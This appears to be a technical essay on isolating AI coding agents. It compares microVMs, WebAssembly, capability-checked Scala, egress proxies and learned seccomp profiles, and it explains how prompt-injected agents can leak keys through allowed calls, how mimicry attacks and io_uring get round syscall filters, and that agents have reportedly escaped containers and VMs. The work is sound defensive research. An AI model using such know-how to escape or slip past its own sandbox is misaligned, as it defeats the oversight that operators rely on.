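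Preparing a new sandbox for each command would also require knowing what the command needs. In 30.8 percent of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent imported new packages after its first turn. With one sandbox per session, packages the agent installs remain available on later turns.

The drawback of a VM is that it holds memory until the task ends. The harness sits idle while the model generates text, then a compiler or a test may suddenly need several gigabytes. Afterwards, the host often can't tell which memory the VM no longer needs. In *Tide*, Wu and colleagues have the harness provide this information. It marks its own memory as idle when it starts waiting for the model, and a command's memory as disposable when the command's process tree has exited. On six tasks with three harnesses, this reduced the memory the host had to provide by 34 to 45 percent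 and lengthened runs by 1 to 5 percent, though they ran each task only once per harness.

The VM protects the host from the session as a whole, but it does not protect commands in a shared session from one another. A malicious package that the agent installs early on can tamper with the compiler it uses later, or with the harness if that runs in the same VM.

### Agents without a shell

The second approach restricts what generated code can express. WebAssembly is an instruction format designed for running compiled code safely in web browsers. A WebAssembly program, known as a module, cannot make a system call. It can only compute in its own memory and call functions that the host provides. If the host provides no function for opening a network connection, the module cannot open one. To get around these limits, according to shayon.dev, an attacker would have to find a flaw in the runtime,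 the program that executes the module.

A WebAssembly-only agent has two tools in place of a shell. One compiles source code, such as Rust, into a module, and the other runs the module with access only to the directories the model names in its request. The harness can refuse directories outside the project. Its log then lists every directory each program could have changed, whereas a shell log entry such as "python3 build.py" doesn't show what the script could have changed. The runtime can also stop a program after a fixed number of instructions, which ends an infinite loop at the same point regardless of the machine's speed.

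The build example could not run this way because its script starts git and gcc, and a WebAssembly module cannot start other programs. The agent could still write and test small programs of its own, but it could not work on a typical software project with the project's existing build tools. Libraries that run their own scripts during installation would not work either, because those scripts need an ordinary operating system. Python is possible if the interpreter runs as a WebAssembly module. shayon.dev at first judged WebAssembly not yet viable for arbitrary Python, but added a correction a few days later saying that Python's developers now support WebAssembly as a target and that the Pyodide project runs common data packages such as NumPy and pandas. WebAssembly is therefore better suited to agents that analyze data than to agents that maintain software.

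A restricted interpreter is a similar idea on a smaller scale. Monty, from the company Pydantic, is a Python interpreter written from scratch in Rust. Such an interpreter can leave out every feature that reaches the operating system and let a script call only the functions the harness supplies. This is enough for a script that fetches ten customer records with one of the agent's tools and adds up a column, but not for packages such as NumPy, which contain compiled code written for the standard interpreter.

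One reason to write a new interpreter is that people have tried to restrict standard Python from within and given up. Early versions had a restricted mode, provided by modules named *rexec* and *Bastion*. Python's developers disabled both modules in version 2.3, released in 2003, because changes to the language had opened holes in them, and left them out of Python 3. Victor Stinner, one of Python's developers, later built a replacement called pysandbox but abandoned it in 2013.

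Python programs can inspect almost any object while they run and reach other objects through it, so a script may still reach a dangerous function that has been hidden. The standard interpreter is also a large C program, and a bug anywhere in it may let a script past checks written in Python. Stinner kept adding protections until ordinary programs no longer worked properly. He concluded that the sandbox should go around the interpreter, which is where gVisor and microVMs put it.

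### Checking the code before it runs

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, keep a full programming language but have a compiler check each piece of generated code before it runs. They use Scala 3, whose compiler knows the type of every value. A programmer writes a request with the expected type of the result:

```
agent[Int]("subtract 50 and return the new balance")
```

The model then writes Scala code, and the compiler checks it as if a person had typed it at that place in the program. In one example, the balance is 100, and the model's code subtracts 50 but returns text instead of a number. The compiler rejects all of the code, so the balance stays at 100. The model receives the error message and tries again. Python would have subtracted the 50 before the wrong result caused any error.

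The same check can limit what the code may do. LACUNA uses capabilities, which are ordinary values that authorize an action, such as reading files. They are unrelated to Linux capabilities. Code can read a file only if the surrounding program has given it the matching value. If the programmer provides a capability for files but none for the network, the compiler will accept code that reads a document but reject code that sends it over the network. The compiler also rejects attempts to keep a capability for later. Inside a block that permits reading files, generated code may return a file's text, but not a function that would read files after the block has ended.

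Two features of Scala bypass these checks. Reflection lets a program look up and use its own parts by name while it runs, and another feature lets it start external programs, which the Scala compiler cannot check. Zhao and colleagues recommend a compiler setting called safe mode, which forbids both. But an agent in safe mode cannot start git or gcc by itself, so it can't do much of the same work that a WebAssembly-only agent can't do, unless the programmer writes a function for each program it needs.

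LACUNA also made agents less successful. On 392 simulated customer service tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0 percent with LACUNA and 90.0 percent with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues describe the results as on par, but 14 percentage points is a large difference. With a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 29.1 and 33.2 percent, and on one group of tasks the compiler rejected 89 percent of the code it wrote. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because models are trained on less Scala than Python.

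In tests of LACUNA with two models, prompt injections achieved the attacker's goal in 8 of 1,898 attempts. Two earlier systems with similar aims each allowed one success. The tests did not include an unprotected agent, so they don't show how many of the attacks would have worked without protection. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that LACUNA cannot stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a capability that the task needs.

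### Controlling what leaves the sandbox

The main objection to separate kernels is that they also can't stop an agent from misusing the permissions it has been given. Rozen, the chief executive of ARMO, gives the example of an office assistant that can read company documents and post on Slack. A hidden instruction makes it post a confidential document in a public channel. The agent has permission for both actions, and it never leaves its container or exploits a flaw. For agents like this, Rozen writes, a microVM is an expensive wall while "the threat is walking through the front door with a valid key". He recommends ARMO's behavioral monitoring instead, but the objection does not depend on that product.

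In *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*, published in July 2026, Red Hat tried two attacks on three sandbox setups for the same coding agent. One attack tried to send the agent's secrets to another server, and the other used a known flaw in the kernel's cryptographic interface. The setups were a Kata VM without network rules, a policy sandbox on the host's kernel, and the policy sandbox inside a Kata VM. The policy sandbox was NVIDIA's OpenShell, which uses Landlock, seccomp and a network proxy.

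| Attack | Kata VM only | Policy sandbox only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending out secrets | Secrets leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Kernel flaw | Contained | Host compromised | Contained |

Red Hat ran the attacks directly instead of using prompt injection to make a model run them, so the results apply only to the sandboxes. Red Hat also sells the VM product. A seccomp rule against the vulnerable interface, like the one Docker added to its profile in the spring, could have stopped the second attack. But somebody has to know about a flaw before writing a rule for it, and this one had been in Linux for nine years. The VM contained the attack without such a rule.

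Ghosh answers the objection by controlling every way out of the VM. A VM in Tracekit Box has no network card and can exchange data with the host only through three numbered channels, which a program on the host controls. When generated code runs *pip install*, a small program in the VM passes the request through one of these channels to a proxy on the host. The proxy looks up the server's address itself, refuses internal addresses, and checks the server's name against a list of allowed servers. A separate program that the agent can't reach must also approve the connection and sign a record of it. If the server is not on the list, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. The user's real access keys stay outside the VM, but the operator must still decide which of them the agent may use.

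Files leave the VM under similar control. The agent works on a copy of the project, and its changes come back as a patch that the user applies after the agent has finished. The signing program decides whether to allow each file, and files that could run code later, such as automated build instructions, need the user's explicit consent. The copy does not include the .git directory, so generated code cannot add an attacker's server to the project's git settings, as it did in the four attacks that AgentSpy missed. The *git diff* in the build example would also fail without that directory.

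All 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks passed on real hardware. In one, the VM installed a package from the Python registry. In others, the proxy blocked a host not on the list and an attempt to send a key in the wrong place. Ghosh has not measured the system's speed beyond timing these tests, or yet tested it with a capable agent that tries to escape the VM. The system also does not yet use the extra confinement that Firecracker offers for its own process on the host.

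Tracekit Box controls which hosts the agent can contact, but not what it sends to them. If Slack were an allowed host, the assistant in Rozen's example could still post the confidential document there. An allowed host may also pass data on to other hosts, as a download service can if it fetches files from any address in a request. Ghosh concedes both points and recommends allowing fewer hosts. Restricting hosts therefore works well for an agent that needs a package registry and little else, but less well for one whose job is to send messages to people.

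The boundary can also fail. Agents have already escaped from both containers and virtual machines (VMs), according to *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026). Its design moves the supervisor that checks files and connections into a second VM and uses processor features to isolate the two VMs from each other and from the host. The supervisor can then enforce its rules even if generated code has taken over the host or the kernel of its own VM. In a prototype, file operations and short network messages became less than 15 percent slower, but network throughput fell by half or more. The prototype is built for recent Arm processors, and running the design on most servers would require changes to the equivalent processors from Intel and AMD.

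## Can observation ever cover what an agent will do?

A system-call profile built from trial sessions and applied on the host's kernel works only if later sessions rarely need a call that no trial session made. That depends on how soon the set of calls stops growing and whether it stays the same afterwards. A microVM doesn't require predicting the system calls made inside it.

### One list for the whole process tree

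Because child processes inherit filters, a profile that the harness puts on bash must allow what bash needs and whatever any program below bash needs. If *S(p)* is the set of calls that program *p* makes itself, and *c1*, *c2* and so on are the programs it starts, the profile for *p* must allow

```
A(p) = S(p) ∪ A(c1) ∪ A(c2) ∪ ...
```

where ∪ joins two sets and drops the duplicates. With invented and much shortened lists, the build example might look like this:

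```
bash              clone, execve, openat, read, write, pipe2
python3           clone, execve, openat, read, write, lseek
git               openat, read, write, readlink
gcc and helpers   vfork, execve, openat, read, write, unlink
```

The union has ten system calls, and a trial that included the build would record all of them. Suppose the user then lets two sub-agents work on the project at once. To stop their builds from colliding, the model starts the next build with `flock build.lock python3 build.py`. The flock program locks a file by making a system call, also named *flock*, that none of the other programs made. The kernel blocks the call and the build never starts, although every program in the build ran during the trial. The operator can add *flock* to the profile, but every process in the tree may then use it.

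In *SysXCHG*, Gaidis, Atlidakis and Kemerlis (2023) estimated how much descendants add for real programs. They took two dozen shell scripts from a benchmark collection and listed the calls each program could make. To make the lists, they used *sysfilter* (DeMarinis, Williams-King and colleagues), a tool that analyzes compiled programs without running them and is meant to find every call a program could make on any input.

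| Program | Calls for itself | Calls including descendants |
|---|---|---|
| bash | 84 | 100 to 176 |
| make | 74 | 123 |
| sh | 68 | 77 to 138 |
| xargs | 51 | 52 to 109 |
| collect2 | 46 | 58 |

The longest list, 176 calls, came from a script that compiles software packages, work that resembles much of what a coding agent does. The script ran 69 other programs. An audio processing script ran only three and still needed 173 calls, so one tool with many features can lengthen a profile as much as dozens of simple ones. Programs that don't run others are easier to confine. DeMarinis and colleagues found that about 45 percent of roughly 30,000 C and C++ programs in the Debian distribution never use *execve*, so their lists don't need to include another program's calls.

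Gaidis and colleagues propose replacing the filter whenever a process loads a new program. Each program file contains its own list of allowed system calls, and a modified kernel installs that list during *execve* and discards the previous program's. Bash would then be limited to its own 84 calls, whatever programs it starts. With the faster of two filter designs, this slowed the larger benchmarks by at most 1.71 percent.

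Generated code fits this scheme badly in two ways. First, the Python interpreter is a single program file, so its list has to suit every script that a model might write. Second, agents can compile new programs. The kernel places no limits on a program without a list, so an attacker could escape the limits by creating such a program. Gaidis and colleagues prevent this by requiring a digital signature on programs, but an agent that compiles a project and runs the result is running a program that nobody has signed.

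### Estimating what the trial missed

During the Second World War, Alan Turing devised a way to use the items that appear only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The numbers that follow are illustrative, since no study of agents has published the counts the method needs.

Suppose an operator records 200 sessions and finds 6 system calls that each occur in exactly one session. A session picked at random from the 200 contains, on average, 6/200 = 0.03 calls that occur in none of the other 199. The next session should contain about as many new calls on average, because comparing it with the first 200 is nearly the same as comparing one of those sessions with the other 199.

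The algebra is short. Let *p* be the probability that a session uses a given call, and let the sums run over all calls. After *n* sessions, the expected values are

```
new calls in the next session               Σ p × (1 − p)^n
calls seen in exactly one session, / n      Σ p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)
```

The terms differ only by a factor of 1 − *p*, which is close to 1 for the rare calls that a trial is likely to miss.

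If the operator now enforces the profile and the agents run 500 sessions a day, a rate of 0.03 means sessions would need an unrecorded call about 15 times a day. At most 3 percent of sessions would be affected, and fewer if some need several such calls. The estimate is rough because it depends on a count of only six. A long-run average anywhere from about 2 to 13 is compatible with that count, so the daily figure could be anywhere from about 5 to 33.

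An operator with enough sessions to see fifteen failures a day can also learn quickly. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one session in 500 needs a new call, the operator has to see about 1,500 sessions in a row without one. That takes three days at 500 sessions a day. A single developer who starts five sessions a day would need 300 days, and the software would have changed several times before then.

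### Sessions that do not resemble the trial

The estimate assumes that sessions are independent and come from the same unchanging source. Sessions on the same project are not independent. Suppose the 200 sessions come from ten projects with 20 sessions each, and one project's tests use a certain call in every session. That call occurs in 20 sessions, so it is not among the six, even though the other nine projects never use it.

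An operator can estimate how many new calls a new project will bring by counting projects instead of sessions. If 12 different calls each occur in exactly one of the ten recorded projects, the next project should bring about 12/10 = 1.2 new calls. From the same recordings, the operator can therefore expect almost no refusals in another session on a familiar project, but at least one, on average, in a new project.

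An agent's behavior can also change when its model is updated. The new model may regularly call a tool that the old one had practically no chance of calling, so no realistic number of earlier sessions would have revealed those calls.

Library updates can have this effect even when the model, the project and the commands stay the same. In August 2021, version 2.34 of glibc, the C library in most Linux distributions, began to create threads with a newer system call, *clone3*, instead of *clone*. Docker's default profile blocked *clone3* with the error "operation not permitted". glibc did not try *clone* after this error, so programs in containers with the newest releases of Fedora and Ubuntu could not start threads.

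Docker could not allow *clone3* because the call receives its options through a pointer, so a filter cannot distinguish a request for a thread from a request for a new namespace, which the profile is supposed to block. In October 2021, Docker 20.10.10 began returning the error for a system call that the kernel does not have. glibc then falls back to *clone*, whose options a filter can read.

A profile recorded before the update would list *clone* but not *clone3*, so it would break the same programs if it returned the same error. Docker's engineers, who maintain one profile for millions of users, fixed theirs within three months, but an operator with a recorded profile has to find and fix the problem alone. Returning "no such call" for every unlisted call avoids some of these failures, but only in programs whose developers wrote a fallback.

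Even a company's own program can do things in production that it never did in testing. According to sysdesign-wiki, Figma, which makes design software, found that one of its servers ran very rare parts of its code in production that neither testing nor internal use had reached. The same page lists library upgrades, language runtime upgrades, and differences between ARM and Intel processors among the causes of new calls.

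An attacker deliberately breaks the assumptions by choosing a system call because the attack needs it. If the profile lacks that call, the kernel refuses it, as intended. But if legitimate sessions cause 15 refusals a day, the operator may mistake the attacker's call for another legitimate one that the trial missed and add it to the profile.

### Refusals change the behavior

In logging mode, the *flock* call from the example succeeds and the build runs. Under enforcement, the kernel refuses the call, and the agent may try another way to lock the build. One common method is to create a directory, because `mkdir build.lock` fails if the directory already exists. The agent might use *mkdir* to take the lock and *rmdir* to release it, but neither call is in the profile, so the kernel refuses again. A longer trial in logging mode would not have recorded these calls being used for locking, because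 the agent had no reason to try them while *flock* worked.

Agents do change course after failures, as one did when it turned to curl during a run of the citation task. Enforcing a profile derived from observation causes failures that did not happen during the trial, so the agent may behave differently than it did when the operator measured it. It may give up early and make fewer calls, or try several alternatives and make many new ones.

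Fixed programs also make unusual calls when something goes wrong. Pancholi, Kellas and colleagues (2026), in *Santa*, attacked an old version of the web server Nginx that was running under a learned profile. The first step of the attack made a worker process attempt *tgkill*, a call that sends a signal to a thread and that the server had not used in normal operation. Code analysis can find Nginx's error handling in advance, but it cannot do the same for an agent's response to an error, which does not exist until the model generates it.

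Operators could reduce this problem by running part of the trial under enforcement, recording what the agent attempts after each refusal, and revising the list. Each revision changes which calls the kernel refuses, so the process would take several rounds and may not settle quickly. The studies by Bühler, King and Zheng and their colleagues recorded agents but did not enforce profiles learned from those recordings, so they cannot show how large the effect is.

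### Attacks during the trial

A recorded profile allows whatever happened during the trial, including any attack. Kang and colleagues assume that nobody attacks a container while they profile it, on the grounds that cloud providers scan images for flaws before using them. They also profile containers offline, with workloads they chose. The assumption is reasonable under those conditions.

Scanning the image and the harness gives much weaker assurance when an agent does real work during its trial, because the agent then reads web pages, error messages and other people's source code, any of which may contain a prompt injection. The trials that ARMO describes as typical last two to four weeks. At 500 sessions a day, that is 7,000 to 14,000 sessions, and a baseline built from the union of their calls keeps every call that appears in any session, so one successful injection can add a call permanently.

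The operator could remove calls that only one session made from the profile, since an isolated attack would leave such calls. But legitimate sessions also make some calls this rarely. In the example with 200 sessions, a profile without the six rare calls would have refused something in up to six of the sessions it was built from. Someone would have to review each rare call and decide whether the session that made it was legitimate. This is practical for six calls, but the review doesn't help if the attack used only calls that ordinary sessions also make.

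### Learning after the trial

Pancholi and colleagues avoid a separate trial by letting the profile grow in production and checking each new call before allowing it. Their system, Santa, protects microservices, the small server programs that make up a larger application. Each service starts with an empty list of allowed calls. When it makes an unlisted call, Santa stops the service and starts a hardened copy with extra checks for memory errors or conflicts between threads. The client then sends its request again. If the copy reaches the same call without raising an alarm, Santa adds the call to the list and restarts the normal version. If the copy detects an attack, Santa leaves the list unchanged.

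The hardened copy runs for up to 30 seconds at a time, so Santa can learn several calls before switching back. It learned most calls soon after each service started. Across the test applications, services protected by Santa handled about 7 percent fewer requests per second than unprotected services and nearly twice as many as services that always ran the extra checks. Santa's lists were 46 percent shorter on average than those of SysPart, which relies on code analysis.

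This answers two of the objections for ordinary services, because a library update no longer causes a lasting failure and an attack is not automatically added to the list. But it works only if requests can safely run twice, so Pancholi and colleagues designed Santa for services that keep no data of their own. An agent's harness could rerun a command without asking the model for a new one, but the first attempt may already have deleted files or uploaded a change. Undoing that would require a snapshot of the whole sandbox, and an operator who has put the agent in a microVM to get snapshots has less need for a recorded profile.

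The check is also poorly suited to agents, because the hardened copy detects attacks that corrupt a program's memory. A Python script that reads the user's keys and sends them to a stranger doesn't corrupt memory, so the copy wouldn't flag it and Santa would allow the calls.

Pancholi and colleagues discuss an attacker who first sends harmless requests that use new calls, then exploits those calls later. In the services they study, the attacker can introduce only calls that the service's own code can make on some input. A general-purpose interpreter removes this limit, since Python's standard *ctypes* module lets a script request any system call by number. Pancholi and colleagues recommend combining Santa with a denylist of high-risk calls that it must never learn. For an agent, that denylist would provide much of the protection, and an operator can write it without any observation.

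### Where the list might level off

The strongest reply to these objections is that the set of system calls an agent uses may stop growing even though its commands keep changing. Linux 6.0.8, the version Gaidis and colleagues used, has 361 system calls, so the set cannot grow beyond that, and a profile is useful if the growth stops early.

In the servers that Wan and colleagues traced, the number of calls soon leveled off, but before that it had risen again in several of them when the kind of work changed, such as when the first web request arrived or the testers connected to the Redis database from inside its container. A flat curve means the current kind of work has produced all its calls, but it does not predict what the next kind will need.

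Measurements of interpreters are more encouraging. The comparison by Pancholi and colleagues includes three services written in Python and three that run on Node:

| Service | Language | Calls recorded in use | Calls found by sysfilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product page | Python | 55 | 173 |
| Email | Python | 56 | 173 |
| Recommendations | Python | 55 | 173 |
| Ratings | JavaScript (Node) | 39 | 137 |
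| Currency conversion | JavaScript (Node) | 53 | 137 |
| Payment | JavaScript (Node) | 53 | 137 |

The three Python services do different jobs, but each used 55 or 56 system calls, apparently because many of the calls come from the interpreter's own routine work, such as managing memory and reading files. Code analysis gives the same number for every service in a language, presumably because it covers the interpreter and its libraries but not the script. These are web services under a steady load, though, and generated scripts may also start programs, change file permissions or watch directories, so they could use many of the other calls that the analysis found.

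A coding agent's list of allowed system calls has to cover every tool the agent uses. Code analysis found that the package build with 69 programs needed 176 calls, and Python can make 173. If those two lists are nearly the same, the combined list has fewer than 200 calls. If they overlap less, it could approach the roughly 300 that Docker's default profile allows, and the operator would have spent weeks recording a list not much shorter than the one Docker already supplies. Neither study reports the overlap or gives a figure for git.

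Operators could record the calls each tool makes, such as git, gcc or curl, by running tests written for it, and then join the lists, instead of waiting for an agent to use every tool. Kang and colleagues have some evidence that this is safe. When they predicted the calls of two combined conditions from the union of the separate lists, the wrong predictions each included one extra call, so the errors did not block anything. But their conditions were Docker options and database workloads. A combined list would also still not cover a program that the agent installs or compiles later.

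### Computing a profile from each script

If the harness could work out a profile from a script just before running it, no trial would be necessary. *Saphire* (Bulekov, Jahanshahi and Egele, 2021) does something close to this for PHP, which about three-quarters of websites run on their servers. It determines which system calls each built-in PHP function can make, then finds the built-in functions that a script can reach, including through other scripts that it loads. While the script runs, Saphire allows only the matching calls. In tests on 21 web applications and plugins with known flaws, it stopped attackers from running their own code, blocked nothing in normal use, and slowed real applications by less than 2 percent. *HODOR* uses similar analysis for Node applications and produces one list of allowed calls for the main thread and another for the helper threads.

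Lei and Shue argue in *Making (Only) the Right Calls* that Saphire's lists are still too broad, because a single web request may run several scripts that all share one list. Because a process cannot remove a seccomp filter, Saphire also has to restart PHP or keep a separate PHP process for each script. Lei and Shue built a kernel module that changes the list whenever PHP moves from one script to another. It stopped the attacks in all three classes they tested and added less than 3 percent to running time. The need to restart matters less for an agent, since the harness usually starts a new interpreter for each command.

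Scripts can be hard to analyze, however, because a PHP or Python program can construct a function's name while it runs. For this reason, *Minimalist*, a tool that removes unneeded code from PHP applications, cannot guarantee that its analysis finds every function a program may call. Lei and Shue fill such gaps with test runs. A script that the model has just written has no test runs, and collecting some would mean running it without the complete profile that was supposed to make running it safe.

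Programs that the script starts are a bigger obstacle. A PHP script that runs shell commands with *shell_exec* needs permission to create processes and load programs, and Lei and Shue warn that this leaves an attacker wide freedom. In the build example, build.py starts git and gcc. The harness could look for program names in the script and add a precomputed list for each. But the analysis would also have to follow the commands that make reads from a file, the hooks that git may run, and any command that a script assembles from downloaded text.

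It would also have to analyze any program the agent compiles. DeMarinis and colleagues' tool takes less than 30 seconds for about half of Debian's C and C++ programs and less than 200 seconds for about 90 percent. Waiting that long after each build would be tedious in a session with dozens of builds.

JavaScript runtimes have the same gap. Abbadini, Facchinetti and colleagues point out that Node, Deno and Bun offer no isolation guarantees once JavaScript code starts a binary program. Their tool, NatiSand, restricts such programs with Landlock, seccomp and eBPF, so the runtime is no longer the only control on file access and communication between processes. Most of the protection then comes from rules about resources rather than from a computed list of calls.

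Even a perfect analysis would not protect against a script that was malicious from the start. Saphire protects an application written in good faith against code that an attacker adds later. That code usually needs system calls that the original script does not, so the kernel blocks it. With an agent, a prompt injection can shape the script before the analysis begins, so the analysis would list the calls that the attack needs and the kernel would allow them. A per-script profile does help when a harmless script processes hostile data, such as an image that exploits a flaw in a Python library, because the script's text still describes what it should do.

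Lei and Shue can give PHP's *eval*, which runs text as code, a much shorter allowlist than the script around it. Web applications don't normally receive code at run time, so a filter can restrict such code more tightly. An agent's harness, however, receives all its commands at run time.

### Agents with a narrow job

Most of these problems are smaller if the agent has no shell. A support agent that can only look up a customer's order, search a manual and send a reply runs only programs its developers chose. The model decides the sequence of tool calls and their arguments, but neither usually changes which system calls the tools make. Yagubyan's finding that arguments vary more than the choice of tools matters little here, because the arguments are not programs. Such an agent resembles the services that Wan and Pancholi and their colleagues profiled successfully.

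Observation can partly cover what a coding agent will do. Suppose an agent updates the same project's dependencies every night, with a fixed model version, image and set of tools. Its sessions resemble one another, and the operator can start a new trial whenever one of these components changes. But new releases of the dependencies still bring installation scripts that nobody has recorded. The profile may therefore work for weeks and then block a call when a package changes how it installs itself, which is also how an attack through a package would look.

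The available evidence does not support relying on a recorded list of system calls for an assistant that accepts any request on any project. It also doesn't prove that such a list must fail, because the studies of agents do not count distinct system calls.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

A company with many consenting users could test whether observation covers what an agent will do, without blocking any calls at first. Over a few months, it would record every distinct system call in several thousand sessions, along with the program that made it, the project, the model and the image version. It would build a profile from the first four weeks and count the later sessions that need a call outside it. Separate counts for new projects, for the days after a model change and for the days after a library update would show which of these changes most often leads to calls outside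 the profile. The same data would show how much the system calls made by Python, git and the compilers overlap, and how many calls occur in only one session or one project.

Recording alone can't measure how refusing calls changes an agent's behavior. To measure that, the company would run pairs of sessions in disposable microVMs, using the same task and disk image for both sessions in a pair, but enforcing the profile in one and only logging calls in the other. It would then compare how many tasks the agents complete and which calls they attempt. Because two runs of a task differ even under identical conditions, each task would need many pairs. To test for poisoning, the researchers could plant known attacks in a few trial sessions and check whether the finished profile still refuses the calls those attacks use.

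Docker's default profile is the natural comparison because it needs no trial. Observation would be worth the effort for coding agents if the recorded list stayed well below 300 system calls, blocked legitimate work in fewer than one session in a thousand even after a model change, and stopped kernel attacks that Docker's profile lets through. If the list reached that failure rate only by growing almost as long as Docker's, operators would do better to start from Docker's profile and focus on securing files, networks and keys.

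## What a complete system-call list still lets through

If an operator had a list of every system call that a coding agent's work will ever need, the kernel could block all other calls without blocking legitimate work. An attacker who gets code to run through a prompt injection would then be limited to the listed calls, but those are enough to steal or delete files.

### Installing a package and uploading a private key

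The table compares two scripts in simplified form. One installs a package, and the other sends the user's private key to a stranger.

| System call | Installing a package | Uploading a key | What the filter receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| openat | Opens the project's list of packages | Opens the key file | A pointer to the name, and flags for reading |
| read | Reads the list | Reads the key | A file number, a pointer and a length |
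| socket | Creates an internet socket | Creates an internet socket | 2, for IPv4 |
| connect | Contacts the package registry | Contacts the attacker's server | A socket number, a pointer and a length |
| sendto | Requests a package | Sends the key | A socket number, a pointer and a length |
| recvfrom | Receives the package | Receives a confirmation | A socket number, a pointer and a length |

A filter can't follow pointers, so it can't read the file names, addresses or data passed to a system call. The length of the data may differ, but a short private key takes up a few hundred bytes, about as much as an ordinary web request.

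The installation then creates directories, writes files and may start the package's own scripts. The upload needs none of this, so its system calls are a subset of the installation's. Any profile that permits the installation therefore also permits the upload.

A filter also can't refuse *connect* on the grounds that the process has just read a key, because the record it receives, described in *seccomp(2)*, covers only the current call.

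Other attacks also use ordinary calls. Access keys in environment variables are already in the process's memory, so a script can send them without opening a file. The compiler uses *unlink* to delete its intermediate files, and a script can use the same call to empty a home directory.

A profile for a shell, an interpreter and a compiler must also allow *clone* and *execve*. The filter cannot follow the pointer to the program's name, so a profile that lets gcc start also lets any other program start that the user may run. The new program inherits the filter and cannot make calls that the profile blocks, which protects the kernel, but it can still read the key through allowed calls.

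### Attacks that fit a model of normal behavior

Researchers argued about this problem more than twenty years ago, when they were trying to detect attacks with learned models of system calls. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) tested pH, a detector that grew out of work by Forrest and colleagues. pH learns the short sequences of calls that a program normally makes and slows the program down increasingly as unfamiliar sequences accumulate.

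Wagner and Soto define a mimicry attack as one that does its harm through sequences the model accepts. Let *A* be the set of all sequences that the model accepts and *M* the set of all sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack exists exactly when the two sets overlap:

```
A ∩ M ≠ ∅
```

To test this on a real program, Wagner and Soto trained pH for two days on a file-transfer server that handled hundreds of large downloads. pH detected a publicly available attack on the server. They then searched for a variant that pH would accept, but found none at first because no sequence in the training data led to three of the attack's calls, including *execve*. After they chose a different harmful action that did not need those calls and allowed extra calls that had no effect, the search found a sequence that pH would accept with no mismatches. The work took a few hours. They did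 not build a working attack from the sequence, but a separate checking program also accepted it.

A seccomp allowlist is a much weaker model than pH because it ignores order. If *E* is the set of permitted calls, the profile accepts every sequence made up of calls from *E*, which mathematicians write as *E\**. The condition becomes

```
E* ∩ M ≠ ∅
```

so an attack exists as soon as one harmful sequence uses only permitted calls. The upload is such a sequence under any profile that allows package installation, and the attacker does not need to search for it or add extra calls.

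Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, replied that researchers were paying too much attention to mimicry. Somayaji was defending his own work, since he had helped create both pH and the 1996 method, but the argument is serious. Mimicry requires an attacker to inject code into a running program, and Inoue and Somayaji judged that only one of the attacks Forrest and colleagues tested could reasonably have used mimicry. Most of the others exploited mistakes or rarely used features in the program's existing code. Such attacks make the program do something unusual, which a learned model can detect. A defense that skilled attackers can get around can still be useful, as firewalls and virus scanners are.

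They also point out that resisting mimicry has drawbacks. Later researchers added system-call arguments to their models, and one such system detected Wagner and Soto's attack because the extra calls had odd arguments. But a more detailed model needs more training and raises more false alarms. Recording a coding agent's file names and server addresses would cause the same problems.

This argument for learned models is much weaker for generated code. An attacker needs a bug and some skill to inject code into a mail server, but a harness routinely runs new code. A hidden instruction in a web page may be enough to add the attacker's script to that code. The argument also relied on a program having a small set of usual behaviors that most attacks depart from. A general-purpose agent has no such set at the level of individual scripts, because nearly every script is new.

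An attacker doesn't need to know which system calls the seccomp profile allows. Wagner and Soto assumed that attackers would reconstruct an intrusion detector's model of a program by studying similar machines, but a short Python script that uploads a file already makes calls that the profile must allow.

Some damage requires no suspicious system calls. Wagner and Soto give the example of a hijacked mail program that changes "is" to "isn't" in every third message from a company's chief executive. A coding agent under an attacker's influence could similarly reverse a condition in the source code, and the system-call list would show only an ordinary edit to a project file.

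### Operations that bypass the filter

The comparison so far does not account for io_uring, a fast interface for input and output that lets a program request operations without making a system call for each one. The program first makes a single *io_uring_setup* call, and the kernel sets up a ring, which consists of two queues that both of them can access. The program writes requests, such as opening a file or connecting to a server, into one queue. The kernel carries them out and puts the results in the other.

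Seccomp filters system calls but not the requests that a program places in io_uring's queue. For example, a filter that blocks *socket* calls for the kernel's cryptographic functions does not stop a program from creating the same sockets through io_uring. Corbet (2026) writes in LWN's *Weekly Edition for January 22, 2026* that a program with access to io_uring almost certainly has a way to bypass a seccomp sandbox entirely.

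This makes little difference to key theft, because an agent's profile already allows *openat* and *connect*, but it matters for operations the profile is supposed to block. Docker blocks io_uring's three system calls by default because of past flaws in io_uring's code. containerd, another widely used program for running containers, also blocks them. A Google-hosted copy of containerd's source code includes a test that fails if the default profile allows any of the three.

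Agents may try to use io_uring often. grith's *73% of What We Blocked in a Month Was One Syscall* reports 13,613 refused calls to *io_uring_setup* in 29 days on one machine, from 137 of 150 Claude Code sessions and all 31 Codex sessions. The company sells a tool that blocks io_uring and did not identify which programs made the calls, so the figures need independent confirmation. grith thinks the calls probably came from ordinary language runtimes looking for the fastest way to read and write files, and says such programs fall back on normal system calls after a refusal.

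If the figures are typical, a trial that allows io_uring would record *io_uring_setup* in most sessions, so a complete list built from the recording would include the one call that lets programs avoid the list. The operator would have to remove that call by hand. The list might then be missing other calls that programs need, because operations that went through the ring would not have been recorded as system calls. Refusing io_uring from the start of the trial would be safer, because programs would then use normal calls that the recorder logs.

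Linux gained a less drastic option in 2026, when io_uring began to support cBPF filters. Axboe, who maintains io_uring, writes in *io_uring cBPF filter support* (2026) that a container's operator who wanted to filter io_uring operations could previously only block the *io_uring_setup* call entirely. An older feature could limit a ring to certain operations, but a program had to create the ring disabled and apply the limits before using it. Corbet explains that this suits a program that prepares a ring and passes it to a container. It does not help with programs that create their own rings, as an agent's programs would.

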